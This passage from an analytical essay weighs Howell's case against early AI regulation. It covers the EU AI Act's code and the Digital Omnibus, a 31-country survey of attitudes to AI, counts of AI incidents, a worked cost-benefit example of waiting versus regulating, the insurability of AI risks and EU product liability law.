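The safety chapter answers much of Howell's complaint about old harms, at least for the largest models. It names four risks that providers must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Most of these are not problems that regulators knew from credit scoring. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and keep monitoring the model after release.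 But the Code still relies on risk management, so it does not address her deeper objection to that method.

The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, which makes the paperwork a little easier. But following the Code doesn't bring the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would, according to the European Parliament briefing.

The Digital Omnibus deals mainly with cost. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). According to the Omnibus's preamble, late standards and slow preparations by national governments had made the burden "heavier than expected". Besides delaying the high-risk rules, the Omnibus extends some of the relief for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized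 enterprise. It also softens the duty to train staff in AI. Providers and users of AI systems must take measures to support their staff's learning, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

Two further changes bring the Act slightly closer to Howell's position on sectors. The Commission may now limit some duties under the Act where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", whose earlier definition could have made too many products high-risk. The term would cover software that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger, but not software that shortens the wait for the lift.

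Neither change affects the uses listed in Annex III, which she had complained about. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Guidelines can interpret the list but not change it. Some of the amendments add to the regulation, including the new ban and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI.

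The legal scholar Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). This seems about right for a company that sells recruitment software, because it has sixteen more months to prepare for largely the same duties.

### Why governments regulate early

Howell explains early regulation partly by a bias toward action. She told Pethokoukis that when people face something uncertain, the urge to act becomes very strong even if nobody knows what to do. Politicians also want to be seen acting, so new rules work as a "safety valve" for them. In *WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Howell (2025) adds other biases from psychology, such as feeling losses more sharply than equal gains and overestimating both the probability and the severity of rare disasters.

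The Act took more than three years to get from proposal to publication, so as a whole it is a poor example of haste. The chapter on general-purpose models is a better example, because lawmakers wrote much of it in the year after ChatGPT appeared. But psychological biases can also delay action, as when people put off paying for flood defenses until after a flood. A list of biases therefore can't show whether a particular rule came too early.

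Pethokoukis asked why governments had regulated the internet so lightly in the 1990s. Howell suggested that people trusted it because the military had developed it in a controlled setting. Her explanation seems doubtful, because the US Congress did try to restrict indecent material online in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck down the main provisions a year later.

He also raised the argument that modest rules now might be better for innovation in the long run, because a disaster could provoke much harsher ones. Howell answered that this assumes people know what to regulate against. Her reply is fair for unknown harms but doesn't work for known ones, such as fraud.

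### The study of 31 countries

Howell's other explanation is that people in rich democracies want reassurance. Howell (2025) examines survey evidence for this in *WEIRD?*, an article in *AI & Society*. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, a label that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues made popular. In Henrich's theory, people in such societies rely on formal institutions when they deal with strangers, while people elsewhere rely more on family, friends and neighbors. Howell suggests that people in WEIRD societies may now want regulation before they will trust a new technology.

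Her data come from the polling firm Ipsos, which questioned 22,816 adults in 31 countries in May and June 2023. MarketingProfs reports that 78% of Indonesians thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 37% of Americans. Howell ran regressions on the national results to estimate how they varied with each of several factors while holding the others constant. The factors included education, average income, the strength of democratic institutions and "Westernness".

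All four were associated with less positive views of AI. Howell describes the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10, as the most reliable predictor.

Howell (2025), in *WEIRD Reactions to Privacy Regulation*, examines a narrower question, whether people trust AI companies to protect their personal data. She reports that EU membership raised trust by around 6%, while a 1% increase in a country's democracy score lowered it by 3%. The second figure can't be quite right as written, because a 10% higher score would then mean about 30% less trust, and Howell calls the effect small. She probably means that one point on the index lowers trust by three percentage points. If so, EU membership offsets the effect of about two points on the index, roughly the gap between Hungary and Germany.

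Howell attributes the EU effect to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and concludes that having regulation changes how people feel, whether or not it protects them. Her data don't establish this. EU membership is an imperfect stand-in for the GDPR, since Britain, which Ipsos also surveyed, kept almost the same rules after leaving the EU. Europeans may also trust companies more because the law has made companies more careful with data. She would have needed a measure of how well the law works to tell whether people are responding to the protection it provides or just to its existence.

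The sample of 31 countries is also small for this kind of analysis, so a few unusual countries can change the result. The predictors overlap heavily because rich countries tend to be educated and democratic. Much of the evidence that separates income from democracy must come from exceptions such as Singapore, which is very rich but has a middling democracy score.

Another problem is that the respondents may not represent their countries. Howell says the non-WEIRD respondents came from the groups most likely to have met and used AI, and takes this as evidence that ignorance does not explain their optimism. But she also reports that, within countries, trust generally rises with education and income. If the Indonesian sample overrepresents educated city-dwellers, the survey will overstate Indonesia's enthusiasm for AI.

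A separate study, Kiss and Rosa-García's *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (2025), gives the basic pattern some support. It used a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries from late 2024 and early 2025. Acceptance of AI was 0.13 points lower on a seven-point scale for each extra point on the Democracy Index. After controls for income, education, knowledge of AI and other factors, the difference shrank to about 0.05 but remained statistically significant. For trust in AI, it fell from 0.18 to 0.04 and was no longer significant. Kiss and Rosa-García warn that these correlations between countries do not show that democracy causes the attitudes.

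They also suggest a different mechanism, in which people who live under opaque governments may get used to unexplained decisions and so accept them from a machine. If that is right, citizens of democracies are more skeptical because they expect reasons, and a rule requiring explanations would give them something they value for itself. Under Howell's theory, by contrast, almost any visible rule would reassure them.

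Neither study tests whether AI regulation creates trust. Howell notes that none of the surveyed countries had a law like the AI Act in force in 2023. Researchers could now compare attitudes in EU countries before and after the Act's main rules apply, using similar countries outside the EU as a control. If she is right, trust should rise even where the rules have not changed the products.

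## What would she put in its place, and would it work?

Howell offers a set of ideas, not a draft law. In the interview with Pethokoukis and in Howell's October 2024 report, she recommends that governments:

- wait for more information before regulating, with tools "ready to go" if a disaster happens
- write any rules for particular uses of AI
- rely meanwhile on existing law and on developers' own reasons to avoid harm
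- consider how much of the cost of harm society should bear, instead of putting it all on developers
- set up insurance to compensate people who are harmed

The last idea matters most. If governments wait and some people get hurt in the meantime, somebody has to pay them.

### Rules by use, existing law and incentives

Use-specific rules are the most conventional of these proposals. Howell gives a good reason for them in her April 2024 post, where she argues that regulators need to understand the industries that use AI as well as the technology. But some harms have no obvious sector. If people start using an AI office assistant as a therapist, the health regulator may never have reviewed it. A flaw in a popular model could also affect banks, hospitals and law firms at once, and none of their regulators would be responsible for fixing the model.

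Pethokoukis listed consumer protection, product recalls, negligence and product liability as existing law, and Howell agreed that these can deal with disasters after they happen. Neither mentioned that much of this law depends on what was foreseeable. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that American negligence law requires reasonable care to prevent foreseeable injuries, and that product liability covers injuries from foreseeable uses of a defective product. Even strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which applies however careful the defendant was, covers only foreseeable harms.

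If generative AI causes harms that nobody could have foreseen, the victims may lose in court. Many other victims would still win, because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact chain of events. But Howell worries most about the unforeseeable harms, so she needs some form of redress that doesn't depend on fault or foresight.

She also argues that developers have no interest in releasing something harmful. That argument is stronger when the victim is a customer who can tell what went wrong and go elsewhere than when the victim is a stranger, such as a teenager whose classmate makes a fake nude image of her.

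Contracts weaken the incentive further. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A company that pays OpenAI $20,000 a year and loses a $5 million lawsuit over a chatbot's advice could recover at most $20,000 from it. Copyright claims are an exception, since the large developers agree to cover those. Howell worries that regulation will push all the liability onto developers, but at the moment developers are pushing much of it onto the firms that use their models.

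### Ostrom's pastures

Howell suggested to Pethokoukis that Elinor Ostrom's work might be a better guide to AI than product safety. Ostrom, an American political scientist, won the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics for her research on common-pool resources such as fisheries, pastures and groundwater, which are hard to fence off and which people can ruin by taking too much. She found communities that had protected such resources themselves for centuries, though many economists had assumed that only the state or a private owner could. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. Everyone could see who was cheating, and a local official collected the fines.

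Howell brings this up because no single firm controls generative AI from start to finish. Developers build on other people's open-source software, and other firms then build on theirs, which means many people could prevent or reduce a harm. She didn't develop the idea in the interview. One version of it already exists in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw customarily tell the maker privately and allow time to fix it before they publish.

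Grazing uses up a pasture's grass, but one person's use of an AI model leaves just as much of it for everyone else. More importantly, the villagers of Törbel knew each other, could keep outsiders off the pasture, and would suffer themselves if it failed. Anyone can download an open model anonymously and use it against people who have no say in the rules. Ostrom's approach therefore looks promising for a group of hospitals that share a diagnostic tool, but much less so for AI in general.

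### The 123 incidents

Howell's evidence that harm has been rare is a count of 123 incidents in 2023, which she attributed to Stanford. She called this an "infinitesimally small proportion" of all uses of ChatGPT and similar systems.

The number comes from the AI Incident Database, a public archive whose figures Stanford reprints in its annual AI Index. The index's chapter *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) gives self-driving cars that kill pedestrians and facial recognition that leads to wrongful arrests as examples of what the database tracks. So Howell was comparing incidents from every kind of AI with the use of chatbots.

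The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, including deliberate misuse. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who is using a cloned voice, the attempt counts as a near harm. A wrong answer that nobody relies on usually doesn't count. Ten newspaper articles about one event count as one incident, and the editors don't check every factual claim. The 123 incidents may therefore include some that harmed nobody and others that harmed many people.

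The bigger problem is that the database omits any harm that nobody has published an account of. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases of this kind miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that a database probably gives a lower bound for most forms of harm, even if it overcounts some incidents.

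The gap could be large. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 8% of organisations said they had an AI incident in 2025, and half of those said they had three to five. If 8% of just 5,000 companies worldwide had an incident, that would be 400 companies, more than the 362 incidents the database recorded in total that year.

Later counts are also much higher than the one Howell used. The database had 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Counts for earlier years also change as editors find and add old cases. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports that the 2024 figure was a 56.4% increase over 2023, which implies about 149 incidents for 2023 instead of 123. A separate OECD monitor, which automatically searches the news in many languages, found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

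None of this proves that AI is getting more dangerous per use, because people are also using it far more. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends dividing incidents by a measure of exposure, such as the miles that autonomous cars drive in California. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) appears to have found that incidents fell relative to use, which would help Howell's case. But according to the same paper, underreporting is probably heavy and growing, which would produce the same decline.

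Howell's narrow claim survives most of these problems. About 100 million people a week were using ChatGPT in late 2023. Even if each of them used it only once a week, that makes five billion uses a year. If the true number of harms was a thousand times the official count, there was still only about one harm for every 40,000 uses. But that rate isn't very informative. A low rate can be partly the result of strict rules, as it is with plane crashes, and we can't learn much from a 2023 average about a rare catastrophe or the far more capable models of 2026.

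### When does waiting pay?

Howell told Pethokoukis that the usual recommendation under uncertainty is to wait for a little more information. An invented example shows when this is good advice.

Suppose a rule costs $5 billion whenever a government adopts it, and the hazard it addresses has a probability *p* of being real. If the hazard is real and the harm is reversible, waiting costs $15 billion, made up of $10 billion in harm and $5 billion for the rule that the government then adopts. The expected cost of waiting is *p* times $15 billion. An early rule that always works costs $5 billion, so it is worth adopting when *p* is above one in three. If the harm is irreversible and costs $1,000 billion, the early rule is worth adopting when *p* is above one in 200.

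Howell doubts that an early rule would work, because regulators may be guarding against the wrong hazard. If the rule works only with probability *q*, then in the irreversible case it prevents an expected loss of 1,000*pq* and is worth having when that exceeds 5. In the reversible case it is worth having when 15*pq* exceeds 5, assuming that after a failure society bears the harm and pays for a second rule. The table shows how probable the hazard must be for the early rule to be worth having.

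| Chance that the early rule works | Reversible harm | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 67% | 1% |
| 10% | never | 5% |
| 1% | never | 50% |

Howell's doubt carries much more weight when the harm is reversible than when it is irreversible. Many everyday failures are reversible, such as a chatbot promising a customer the wrong refund. For these, a rule with less than a one in three chance of working is never worth adopting, even if everyone is certain that the hazard is real. When the harm is irreversible, a rule with only a 10% chance of working is still worth adopting if the hazard is more than 5% likely.

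She has some good replies. The cost of a rule includes the benefits it delays, which could be enormous. If the early rule cost 200 because it held up new medicines, even a perfect rule would be worthwhile only if the irreversible hazard was more than 20% likely. A bad rule could also make things worse by giving people false confidence, whereas in the example it merely fails.

Howell might also object that nobody can put numbers on *p* and *q*, which is what Knightian uncertainty means. That's fair, but it doesn't favor waiting, because without those numbers nobody can show whether the probability is above or below one in 200.

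Both waiting and acting can be hard to undo. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, told the White House science office that waiting has "option value" because some regulatory costs are irreversible. ICLE would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while gathering evidence. But Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about future rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. Howell wants to protect those firms, and a long wait could leave them unsure what rules to expect.

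The example can also include Pethokoukis's backlash objection, that a disaster could provoke much harsher rules. Suppose that after a reversible disaster, a frightened parliament passes a rule that costs 50 instead of 5. Waiting then costs 60 if the hazard is real, so an early rule that always works is worthwhile when *p* is above one in twelve. Howell replies that people may not know what to regulate against, so *q* may be low. If *q* is one in four, the threshold goes back up to one in three, so her reply can fully offset the objection when the harm is reversible.

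Howell could also have answered that a government with a sensible rule already drafted is less likely to pass a bad one in a panic. That is a good reason to have the tools "ready to go", but somebody has to design and test them before a disaster happens.

The economist Joshua Gans gives the best theoretical support for Howell's view in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He shows that whether to delay AI until people understand its harms depends on how regulators learn. If they learn mainly by watching people use AI, faster adoption can be better because problems come to light sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when society can reverse it. Howell makes much the same point when she asks how anyone will learn about the risks without releasing the technology. By Gans's reasoning, the argument is weaker for open models,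 since nobody can recall the copies.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock start from similar uncertainty in their work on "Radical Optionality". LawAI describes it as research and policy that preserve flexibility while AI's future is unclear. Preserving flexibility requires spending money in advance, not just waiting. A government that wants to be able to act quickly next year needs people who can test models, and probably the power to demand information from developers. Howell would count some of that as overhead.

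### Can anyone insure an unknown?

Knight's theory is a problem for Howell's last proposal. He held that insurers can cover measurable risks, like the roll of a die, but not true uncertainty, and that entrepreneurs earn profits for bearing this uninsurable uncertainty. To set a premium, an insurer normally needs the knowledge that Howell says nobody has.

The American market in 2026 seems to support Knight's argument. CSIS reports that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Most existing policies probably still cover AI, and AIG says it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. CSIS warns that exclusions could become normal at the next round of renewals.

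To explain the retreat, CSIS uses nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982 for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. They ask about:

- the randomness of losses
- the maximum possible loss
- the average loss
- the frequency of losses
- information asymmetry, meaning what customers know and the insurer doesn't
- whether premiums can be adequate
- whether limits on cover are acceptable
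- consistency with public policy
- legality

The Geneva Association (2025), a think tank for the insurance industry, applied the criteria to generative AI. According to CSIS, the technology failed three of them, had significant problems with five and passed one. The failures were maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry, although CSIS's list of key judgments lists frequency instead of average loss. A flaw in one popular model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Past losses have ranged from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so nobody knows what a typical claim costs. Insurers often can't tell which models a customer uses, or how carefully it uses them.

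Some insurers do sell AI cover, so Knight's distinction is less sharp than it looks. One way they do this is to cap the payout. A company that sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $1 million each can lose no more than $1 billion, and it can prepare for that loss without knowing how likely it is. But victims bear any losses above the cap. CSIS puts the limits on specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of cover against claims that run into the billions.

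Risks are harder to pool when many firms depend on the same AI model. If 1,000 firms each have a separate 1% chance of a loss each year, their insurer can expect around ten claims a year. If they all depend on the same model, the insurer may instead get no claims for 99 years and 1,000 in the next. The average is still ten a year, but 1,000 claims at once bankrupt the insurer.

Governments have stepped in for dangers like this before. CSIS cites nuclear accidents in the United States from 1957, and terrorism in Britain from 1993 and in the United States from 2002. The nuclear scheme contains the best answer to Knight. The operators of all the other reactors have to contribute after a serious accident at one, so nobody needs to know the odds beforehand.

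HealthExec quotes Howell as suggesting an insurance fund "potentially at an international level". There is also a precedent for this: the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay victims of tanker spills from levies on companies that receive oil by sea, and the levies vary with the claims. But oil spills are easy to see and usually easy to trace to a ship, whereas an AI fund would constantly have to decide whether AI had caused a loss. Unless developers' contributions rose with the harm they caused, the fund could also make them careless, because others would share the cost.

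A fund could compensate people without requiring proof of fault. New Zealand, Howell's home country, has done this for accidental injuries since 1974, and in return mostly bars injured people from suing for compensation. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), discusses no-fault schemes as a way to compensate people quickly for harm by AI agents. Such a scheme would cover unforeseeable harms that ordinary liability law might miss. But New Zealand's scheme covers personal injury, so a copy of it wouldn't help someone who lost their savings to a deepfake.

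Private insurance may also bring back the risk management that Howell hopes it will replace, with insurers running it. Beazley, a London insurer, asks customers about their AI governance before it covers them. Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. CSIS blames insurers' retreat partly on the lack of accepted AI standards, and wants the government to license independent inspectors and build an incident database. Howell could reply that insurers have their own money at stake and can change a questionnaire faster than the EU can change a law.

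Changes to liability law would also affect insurance. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes easing liability rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars, and strengthening them elsewhere. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No company could pay for a true catastrophe, so he wants courts to award punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster. Developers would then have a reason to be careful in advance, without a regulator telling them how. But courts would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, which again raises the problem of unknown probabilities.

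Stricter liability has its own costs. Mark Geistfeld, another legal scholar, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that blanket strict liability for businesses would duplicate insurance that people already have. Customers would pay for the extra coverage through higher prices, and could end up worse off even if the products became safer.

### What EU law offers the injured

The European Commission planned two laws to help victims. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove in national courts that somebody's fault had led to harm by an AI system. The Commission proposed the directive in September 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. In Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who supported the directive, warns that small European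 firms could back away from AI if insurance becomes too expensive or unavailable.

The other law, the revised Product Liability Directive, survived and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

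The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses. If software unfairly rejects a job applicant, the applicant will still have to rely on other laws, such as those on equal treatment and data protection. The directive also leaves out free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

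The directive's most important provision for Howell's argument is a defence that lets manufacturers escape liability if they show that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. Countries can remove this defence in some circumstances, but where it applies, victims of unknowable harms get nothing under the directive. The defence should help the developer of a hosted model less, because the developer keeps control after release and has to keep up with new knowledge.

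The directive also depends on ex ante rules. If a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Claimants could rely on the AI Act's high-risk duties as such requirements, but the first of those duties won't apply until December 2027.
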